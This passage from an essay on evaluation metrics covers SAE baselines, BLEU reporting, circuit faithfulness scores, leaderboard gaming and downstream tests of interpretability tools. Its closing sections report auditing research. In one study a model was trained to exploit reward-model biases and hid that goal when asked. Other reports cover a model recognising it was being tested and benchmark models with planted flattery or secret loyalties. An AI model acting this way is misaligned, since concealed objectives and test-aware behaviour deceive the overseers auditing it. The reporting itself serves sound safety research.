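Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" the trained SAE, reporting baseline scores of 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline does as well on the other's test. Across two models and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the baselines equal the trained SAE.

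Even so, the gaps are uncomfortably small for metrics meant to show whether an SAE has found a model's real features. Chanin advised developers to avoid some metrics, but none of these three. In Chanin's audit, all three scored an SAE with random weights below a trained one, so they can detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but they are less reliable at detecting one that has learned only half of what it should.

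### What a frozen autoencoder can still learn

A defender of the metrics could reply that the baselines are not really random, because automated interpretation and sparse probing use only the encoder, and the frozen-decoder baseline still trains its encoder. That baseline shows that a feature with an arbitrary direction can respond to a clear concept, but it doesn't show that the response itself is arbitrary. The frozen-encoder baseline is the fairer null for these two metrics. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation, where the trained SAE averaged 0.90, so that metric separates the two clearly. Sparse probing separates them less well, with 0.64 for the frozen encoder and 0.72 for the trained SAE.

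The soft-frozen decoder keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature that was at right angles to the starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but a partial match is still possible and may be enough for the editing test.

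They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lets each direction turn by at most 18 degrees. Variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of the score evidently doesn't depend on how far the directions can turn.

Random features can also carry real information. The frozen encoder's features are random combinations of a trained model's activations, which encode a lot about the text. Among 73,728 combinations, one will probably track sentiment or language fairly well by luck, and sparse probing searches for that one. For the frozen decoder, the researchers matched the random directions to the overall spread of real activations, which raised the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.57.

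The editing scores need to be compared with the score for an edit that does nothing. RAVEL averages whether the intended fact changes and whether the others stay the same, so such an edit should get about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one of the SAEs with a frozen decoder evidently failed to train. It explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was 0.5, no better than guessing. It still scored 0.49 on editing, against 0.53 for the trained SAE. These similar scores probably mean that editing hardly worked with either SAE. The Gemma result in the table is more informative, because the trained SAE scored well above 0.5.

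Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They allow that doing well on the standard tests may be necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE. That seems right, and it means the metrics can still be used to reject bad SAEs. But it doesn't support the common practice of labelling a single feature and then treating a high score as confirmation that the model uses the labelled concept.

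### Good reconstruction without the right features

The same paper includes a test in which the true features are known. The researchers generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four SAE designs under favorable conditions, including the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, which allows exactly 20 active features for every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the features could be found.

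In a more realistic version, some features were active once in 16 inputs and others once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common. With these frequencies, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while ignoring the rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

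TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a more structured artificial dataset from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. With 20 active features, ranking the designs by explained variance gave the same order as ranking them by how well they recovered the true directions. But the design that explained 80 per cent of the variance had an average similarity of only 0.32 to the true directions. Reconstruction can therefore help rank designs even when a high value doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

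### Tests that random directions fail

Other researchers have started to use the frozen decoder as a routine comparison. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on numerical summaries of satellite images. On one dataset, 88 per cent of the features matched at most one of 20 land-cover and similar concepts, while a typical dimension of the original data matched 12. An SAE with a frozen random decoder had the same property, so Benson and colleagues credit it to sparsity rather than training. Training did improve reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as the frozen decoder did.

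Another approach is to find a test that a random baseline fails. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high automated interpretation scores even for SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, but those SAEs did not find the same features when retrained from another random seed. Testing reproducibility might therefore detect problems that the interpretation score misses. Some trained SAEs also fail this test. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in short training runs, reconstruction can appear to have settled while the directions from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

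Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different seeds also have the same effect. Li removed a feature from an image network, separately removed its closest match from the other SAE, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and number of features, and none passed when the second SAE had random directions.

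The zero for random directions is weak evidence, because two features remove nearly the same thing from a layer under Li's criterion only if they point within 30 degrees of each other, and random directions in so many dimensions almost never do. The pass rates for trained SAEs are more informative, since many features evidently depend on the seed. Features that pass are better candidates for something the network uses, although two training runs can also produce the same error.

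## How researchers report and compete on scores

A researcher who knows a metric's weaknesses can allow for them, for instance by adding a second metric or testing whether a gain could be due to chance. Critics had described BLEU's main weaknesses by 2006, but surveys of published papers show that most translation researchers changed their evaluation practices little.

### Evaluation in 769 papers

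In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined the 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two translation systems. Of these, 98.8 per cent reported BLEU, and 74.3 per cent used BLEU alone, with no other metric or human judges. In 2019 and 2020, the share using BLEU alone was 82.1 per cent.

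Marie and colleagues count 108 new metrics from the same decade whose inventors claimed they were better than BLEU. At these conferences, 89 per cent of them never appeared in a translation paper other than the one that introduced them. Researchers presumably kept using BLEU so that readers could compare new results with old ones, and some reviewers insisted on it. In 2017, one reviewer was "rather suspicious" of a paper that gave METEOR scores but no BLEU scores.

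Significance tests became rarer too. Their use peaked in 2011, at 65 per cent of papers, and fell sharply after 2016. The usual test draws many random resamples of the test sentences and counts how often the higher-scoring system stays ahead. To show why testing matters, Marie and colleagues took a strong system's Japanese-to-English output and replaced one sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was not statistically significant, since more than a third of the resamples leave that sentence out. A test can't make up for a poor metric, though. In WMT's 2020 competition for the same language pair, the top system by BLEU led by a statistically significant 1.1 points, but another system ranked first on both chrF and human judgments.

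Before 2015, researchers seldom compared their systems with scores copied from other papers, but they did so in nearly 40 per cent of papers in 2019 and 2020. Researchers who copy a score can't run a significance test, because the other system's output isn't available. They also can't easily tell what caused a difference in scores, since the two teams may have prepared their data differently. Researchers rarely report discarding long training sentences, for example, but in one of Marie and colleagues' experiments, lowering the cutoff from 120 tokens to 60 reduced an English-to-German system's BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6.

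In those two years, 38 papers, or 17.4 per cent, had all five faults: they relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, skipped significance tests, compared systems that used different data, and did not use the tool that makes BLEU scores comparable.

The habit of reporting BLEU seems to have survived. In a newer count, *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) found BLEU in 341 of 345 recent papers, again 98.8 per cent. Only 10.4 per cent used COMET. One good reason for using older metrics is that learned metrics work well for only about a hundred languages, so researchers who work on other languages have little choice but BLEU or chrF.

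### One translation, several BLEU scores

Another problem with copied scores is that two programs can give the same translation different BLEU scores. A program must split the text into tokens before counting n-grams. It may treat "rich-text" as one token or two, and "The" and "the" as the same word or different ones. Each choice changes the n-grams in both the output and the reference.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's output under several common settings. For German into English, BLEU was 31.2 with a popular tokenising script, 33.0 with WMT's official one, and 34.2 when the official script also ignored capital letters. Across 12 language pairs, the choice of tokenisation typically shifted the score by about a point, as much as the improvement many papers claimed.

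Some settings are mistakes. Older systems often replaced rare words with a placeholder. If a researcher accidentally does the same to the reference translation, the placeholders in the two texts match and raise the score. In Post's test, the score for English into Finnish rose from 22.2 to 25.4. Post had noticed the general problem partly because an early version of his own workflow altered the references and changed his scores by half a point. He tried to work out which settings seven influential papers had used, but he couldn't be sure for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

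Post's remedy was a program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the standard references itself, so that users never handle them, and applies WMT's tokenisation to both the output and the references. It also prints a short signature that records the test set, the number of references, the tokeniser, the treatment of capitals and the program's version. Two scores with the same signature are comparable. Post took the idea from researchers who study sentence structure. They had shared one scoring program for decades, and its settings file specified details such as whether punctuation counts.

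Few papers used SacreBLEU at first, but *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls it the "gold standard" for published scores. Its default settings don't suit every text, however. Researchers who translate into sign language write signs as labels such as "HAMBURG1*", and SacreBLEU by default splits off each asterisk as a separate token. The asterisks then match one another, which raises one sentence's score from 10.18 to 25.61 in an example from *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022).

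COMET has the same problem. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that installing it under an outdated version of Python gives users an old release without warning. The old release scores one system's English-to-German output at 0.796 instead of 0.837, and its English-to-Chinese output at 0.911 instead of 0.862. Running COMET at very low numerical precision to save time raised another German score from 0.822 to 0.852, but reduced the share of system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as human judges from 88.5 to 38.5 per cent. Zouhar and colleagues released a tool, sacreCOMET, that prints a signature of the same kind.

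### Ablation choices in circuit scores

Circuit researchers also use one name for many scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths from input to output
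- what to put in place of the original activations, such as zeros, noise, an average or values from another prompt
- whether to do this at every word position or only at some
- whether to start from the normal prompt and damage the signal, or from an altered prompt and restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

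To see how much this matters, they retested the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. Its discoverers had measured the recovered logit difference,

100 × (gap between the two names in the ablated model) / (gap between the two names in the full model),

and reported 87 per cent. They had replaced whole components outside the circuit with averages, at specific word positions. Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they ablated connections instead of components, and lower ones when they ablated every position or used activations from other prompts. Some combinations gave more than 100 per cent. Others gave less than zero, which means that what remained of the model preferred the wrong name. The combination closest to the discoverers' own description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100 per cent.

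A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1 in the full model and 2 and 2 in the ablated one. Dividing the ablated model's average gap by the full model's gives 80 per cent, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts gives 125 per cent. The discoverers had divided the averages, and the other method gives their circuit a substantially higher score. BLEU can also be calculated in two ways. The standard version adds up matches over the whole test set, which gives long sentences more weight, but researchers can instead average the scores of single sentences. Across 492 sets of translations from WMT's 2023 data, Cavalin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between the two versions, and the sentence averages agreed better with human judges.

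An average can also hide how much a circuit's score varies between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model assigned the names almost equal probability. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can look faithful on average even if it matches the model on few of them.

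SacreBLEU worked because researchers only had to agree on a tokenisation, and almost any sensible one will do for ordinary text. Ablation is harder to standardise because the choice of method affects what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this on the Tracr network that calculates the fraction of letters that are "x". One connection in it carries useful information only about the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore seems unnecessary when its signal is replaced with one from another input, which changes nothing, but essential when the signal is replaced with zeros, which destroys the information. An earlier study had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer but searched with activations from other inputs, so its three search methods appeared to make mistakes. When the search used the same kind of ablation as the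 reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The Mary-and-John task involves a similar decision, where neither option is wrong but each sets a different task. Using zeros also removes whatever makes the model predict a name next, so a circuit has to include that mechanism to score well. Using averages over similar prompts preserves it, which leaves only the choice between the two names to explain.

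Some standardisation has followed. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a library that makes it easier to test one circuit under many settings. The MIB benchmark fixed a procedure for its own leaderboard in 2025, so scores there are comparable, but practice still varies elsewhere. Geng and colleagues compared circuits from several sources in October 2026. Three of the four published circuits for language models specified connections, and the fourth specified whole attention heads. The InterpBench circuits specified components, and the researchers had to convert them and check that each still gave the same outputs, because copying the listed connections could omit some signals. A line in each paper recording the six choices, like SacreBLEU's signature, would at least let readers see which scores they can compare.

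### How "quality" and "faithfulness" changed meaning

Marie and colleagues observe that most papers call a difference in BLEU "small", "large" or "significant", as if researchers agreed on what such a difference means for a reader. This is a mild form of construct drift, since the same researchers would agree, if asked, that BLEU is only a proxy.

Outside research, BLEU scores have been treated even more directly as grades of quality. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*, a guide for customers, has a table that matches score ranges to descriptions of quality. Below 10, a translation is "almost useless". From 30 to 40 it is "understandable to good", and above 60 the quality is "often better than human". Google calls the table a rough guideline and lists BLEU's limits on the same page, but the descriptions are the same for every language, kind of text and number of references.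 In IBM's first test, the better of the two human translators scored 0.26, or 26 on this scale. By Google's table, that translator's work has "significant grammatical errors". A score above 60 shows that a program's wording is unusually close to one particular translation, which is different from being better than a human translator and can even mean that the program saw the reference in training.

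The meaning of "faithfulness" has shifted in a similar way. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to a model's true reasoning. Miller and colleagues start from that idea, citing the paper, but measure faithfulness by how similar the ablated model's outputs are to the full model's. For the Mary-and-John circuit, they use its discoverers' definition, which is the percentage of a logit difference that the circuit recovers. A circuit can be 120 per cent faithful under this definition, which would make no sense under Jacovi and Goldberg's.

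According to Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, mechanistic interpretability researchers currently call a method faithful if it picks out features that causally affect the model's output, which they verify by intervening on the model. In their example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", and one neuron controls the masculine article. In an invented dataset where all doctors are men and all men are doctors, the neuron could represent either the profession or the gender. Intervening on the neuron confirms that it matters but doesn't show which description is right. Both descriptions count as faithful in the current sense, but they give different accounts of the model's reasoning, and only the profession description would show that the model is biased.

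So the meaning has shifted, at least in research on circuits. It is less clear whether the shift has misled anyone, because many of these papers define their metric openly. Marie and colleagues urged other fields to survey their own papers. A survey of circuit papers could show how many draw conclusions about a model's reasoning from a recovered logit difference alone. The shift may be harder to correct than it was in translation, where any bilingual reader could object when a bad sentence scored well.

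### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena shows how competition can affect a ranking once companies care about it. Users of the website type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The organisers, LMArena, convert the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

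*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Academic laboratories tested none in those months. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average because it is partly due to luck.

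To measure the gain from testing several versions, Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also reports a simulation, but its figures conflict. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 versions.

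LMArena's organisers reply in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. They estimate a gain of around 11 points for 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and expect it to disappear as new votes come in. They also say that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. Both sides have an interest in the result, and several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models.

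Choosing the higher of two scores that differ only by chance biases the result, so the overlapping margins don't settle the matter. The margins were about ±21 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 identical models would therefore score roughly two standard deviations too high on average, or a little over 20 points. More votes would shrink this error. A gain of 100 points would require real differences between the versions, and LMArena can fairly say that a benchmark is meant to help a company find its best model.

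But "best" here means best liked by the Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues tested models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts similar to the Arena's, with a language model as judge. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. As LMArena points out, this was not a test on the Arena itself, but it does suggest that companies with more Arena data can tailor a model to the leaderboard.

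LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes, if the developer tested more than ten versions at once. Singh and colleagues had asked it to go further and ban the withdrawal of any score. Interpretability leaderboards are too small to attract this kind of effort, but a researcher can still try thirty autoencoders privately and report the best one. Chanin's thresholds for a reliable difference assume that each autoencoder was tested once, so the best of thirty should have to meet a higher threshold.

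### Choosing the tasks

A leaderboard's organisers can also influence who wins through their choice of tasks, even if nobody games it. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, re-ranked about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, which averages scores on eight tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings for the top three places. Many of the models were variations on one design and probably had similar scores, so some of this instability just means that no model was clearly best.

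Dehghani and colleagues worry more about fields without an agreed benchmark, where researchers can choose tasks that suit their method. Circuit research had no agreed benchmark before MIB, and the Mary-and-John task became its usual example. An agreed benchmark stops researchers from choosing their own tasks but gives them a fixed target. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares such a benchmark to an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates, and asks how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set of tasks that would be enough. This gives limited protection, because a developer could still cheat with a set that is larger than necessary.

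### Reused test data and flawed metrics

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of competition on the same test data had produced image recognition models that do well only on those examples. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

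If the later models had merely adapted to the old test images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, the gains grew. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly

1.11 × (old accuracy) − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old images was worth 1.11 points on the new ones. For CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.69. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the old ImageNet accuracies by selecting the easiest new images.

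*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and a hidden part decides the winner. Some competitions had up to 35,000 submissions, yet scores on the two parts were usually very close. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had larger gaps. One of these had not split its data at random, three had tiny test sets, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as a safeguard. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) is less reassuring. It reports that repeatedly consulting the same validation data did some harm in about 40 per cent of automatic searches for a model's best settings.

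These findings are good news about test data, but they say little about BLEU. A score can mislead in two ways:

score on the test set − true quality = (score on the test set − average score on all such data) + (average score on all such data − true quality).

Reusing a test set enlarges the first bracket, which researchers can detect by testing on fresh data from the same source. The second bracket is the metric's own error, and collecting more data does not change it. This error is small for image recognition, because accuracy just counts correct labels, but it can be large for translation. WMT issued new test texts every year, and BLEU would have underrated Systran on all of them. Researchers can find such an error using the old test data, but they need a better criterion, such as human judges.

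The same applies to explanations. Hsia and colleagues' wrapped network would get its inflated scores on any new film reviews, and a circuit that outperforms the model it should describe can still score well on CPR even though MIB's test set is private. The first bracket is easier for interpretability researchers to deal with, because for many tasks a program can easily write new prompts, but many studies still use few. If a circuit agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, the standard error of that figure is 3 percentage points with 100 prompts and 0.3 with 10,000. Even 10,000 prompts can amount to a small test if they are too alike. The prompts for the GPT-2 circuit came from only 15 sentence templates, a problem similar to having 4,000 brain recordings from seven people.

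## Whether better scores make for more useful translations and explanations

People use translations to follow foreign news, answer customers or get a draft that a professional can correct. They use explanations to find faults in a model, change its behaviour or predict what it will do. Researchers can test how well both serve these purposes, which is called extrinsic evaluation. This takes more work than calculating a score, but a team needs it to find out whether a higher score means more useful translations or explanations.

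### Translations at work

Many professional translators now correct machine output instead of starting from scratch, so an agency can measure the value of a better system in working time. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) had professionals correct English-to-Spanish output from phrase-based systems of deliberately varied quality. Editing time fell by about 0.16 seconds per word, or 3 to 4 per cent, for each additional BLEU point. For a thousand-word text, that saves less than three minutes out of a little over an hour. The system with the lowest BLEU score also led to the worst finished translations, so the editors evidently didn't correct some of its mistakes.

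These were good conditions for BLEU, because the systems were all of one type and differed widely in quality. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Popel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with high-quality neural systems. More than 30 professionals corrected translations from English into Czech. They made fewer changes to the output of better systems, but their working time had no simple relationship to system quality, and BLEU did not consistently predict either the time or the quality of the corrected translations. An editor has to read and check a sentence even if it needs no changes, which may be why fewer corrections did not reliably save time.

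For people who only want the gist of a text, the natural test of a machine translation is reading comprehension, in which readers see only the translation and answer questions about the original. Forcada and colleagues (2018) compared this with a cheaper test, in which readers use the machine translation to fill gaps in a human translation. The two tests mostly ranked the systems in the same order, but gap-filling results varied so much between readers that it was hard to tell the systems apart.

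In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2023) translated questions and requests into English, gave them to programs that handle only English, and recorded whether each program still did its job. The programs answered questions, kept track of what a user wanted in a conversation, or turned a request into a formal command. Scores for individual translations from chrF, COMET and other metrics had a negligible correlation with the programs' success. A translation can get nearly every word right and still cause a failure, for example by changing the time of a restaurant booking from seven to eight. Metrics are weakest on single sentences, though, so average scores might still predict which of two translation systems would cause fewer failures.

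### Autoencoders against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) put sparse autoencoders to a similar test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They argued that a method which really improves our understanding of models should help with some practical task where success is hard to fake. They chose probing, which means training a small classifier to read a property of a text from a model's activations. A company might use a probe to spot dangerous requests.

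Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. The ordinary probes applied logistic regression and four other standard methods directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used up to 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They then asked whether a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get better results on new test data if SAE probes were among the options.

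With plenty of training data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average as a result. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, since a ready-made list of meaningful features should make up for poor data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and mislabeled up to half the examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions.

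They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations. Anyone who saw only the English results would have called it a "living room" feature, and a good automated interpretation score would have supported that mistake.

Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the SAE probe use every word of a text, while the ordinary probe used only the last. The SAE probe then outperformed the ordinary one on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. When they also gave the ordinary probe a good way to use every word, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

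Much of the work on new SAE designs had aimed at more accurate reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, a period in which the usual scores improved, and found only a slight upward trend in probing performance, which was not statistically significant. They acknowledge that probing is "still a proxy", and that even a perfect list of a model's features might help a probe only a little.

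SAEBench has since added a version of the test, sae-probes, which did best of the metrics in Chanin's audit. This makes the test a proxy in another sense, because a developer can now use it to compare two autoencoders without comparing either with logistic regression, which was the point of the original study.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways the training examples did not cover. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the disguised requests. Probes built from SAE features fitted the training examples but did clearly worse on the disguised requests, and training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team announced that it would give lower priority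 to fundamental SAE research. The two studies are not fully independent, since Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

Both comparisons favour ordinary probes in one respect, because the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. An SAE might be more useful for noticing something unexpected. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a highly predictive SAE feature responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to discover that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones often with a space. They were later able to find the same flaw with logistic regression, by looking at which words it responded to most. But they had noticed it first using the SAE, and its features came with ready-made tools for browsing examples.

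### Steering

Another use for a feature is steering, which means adding its direction to a model's activations to make the model write about a concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this for 500 concepts at each of four locations in two Gemma models. They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

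3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of zero makes the score zero. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

The simplest competing method was difference-in-means, which averages the activations for texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and uses the result as the direction. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. The table shows averages over the four locations. Detection scores are AUCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

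| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | none |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, and its advantage grew with model size. On the larger Gemma model, prompting scored about 1.07, while SAE features stayed below 0.2.

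The table also shows that a method's detection score is a poor guide to how well it steers. The linear probe is among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose better SAE features, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but steering got slightly worse. A classifier that only counts the words in a text, without using the model's activations, detected concepts better than the SAE features chosen with labels. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything in the model.

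Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE results partly to the labels. They took their concepts from an automatic labelling system that tends to describe features with single words and miss more abstract meanings. If a label is wrong, a feature can steer the model well towards something else and still get a low score.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling features differently. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and matched SAE features with the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining that had averaged 0.62 in the original study. On the concept rating alone, they scored nearly as high as prompting.

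This shows that SAE features can steer much better than *AxBench* suggested, though the comparison with LoRA favors the SAE features. Wu and colleagues tested a sample of features with their existing labels, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched one of their tags. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, probably because they were simpler. LoRA might have improved too, but its score comes from the old concepts. Even so, an unhelpful set of labels had made SAE steering look worse than it was, much as stilted reference translations had made some translation systems look worse.

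Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and don't expect it to replace prompting in products. They value it as a way to check a feature's label, since the label is probably right if strengthening the feature produces the concept it names. Prompting can't provide that check, however well it controls the model's output.

Prompting can also be a poor substitute. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, gives an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Telling the model that the situation is real could easily make it more suspicious. The researchers instead weakened the internal directions associated with being tested and watched how the model's behaviour changed.

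### Finding a planted flaw

A more demanding test is to give investigators a model with a secret flaw and see whether they find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a program that rates answers and has biases of its own. The team trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also began to exploit biases they had left out of the second stage. It had apparently learned a general goal of getting high ratings from reward models, which it did not reveal when asked.

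Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing about its hidden goal. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they discovered the goal using methods that included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches through the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not discover the goal.

The game shows that such an investigation is possible, but it is a poor way to compare methods. It involved only four teams and one model, and a team's success depended on its members' skill as well as their tools. Access to the training data also helped a great deal, because the data included documents describing the biases the model was exploiting. Someone investigating a real model might not find anything so explicit.

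Later researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times with different tools. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. It found that some tools that worked well in separate tests did not help the agent much. The agent did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals, such as programs that generate varied prompts. For the tools that helped little, good scores again did not carry over to use, perhaps because the agent misjudged when to try them or whether to believe their results.

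In May 2026, Anthropic reported better results for an interpretability tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, rewarding both when the reconstruction was accurate. On an automated test that required a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with the baseline tools. They could succeed even without the training data that had been so useful in 2025.

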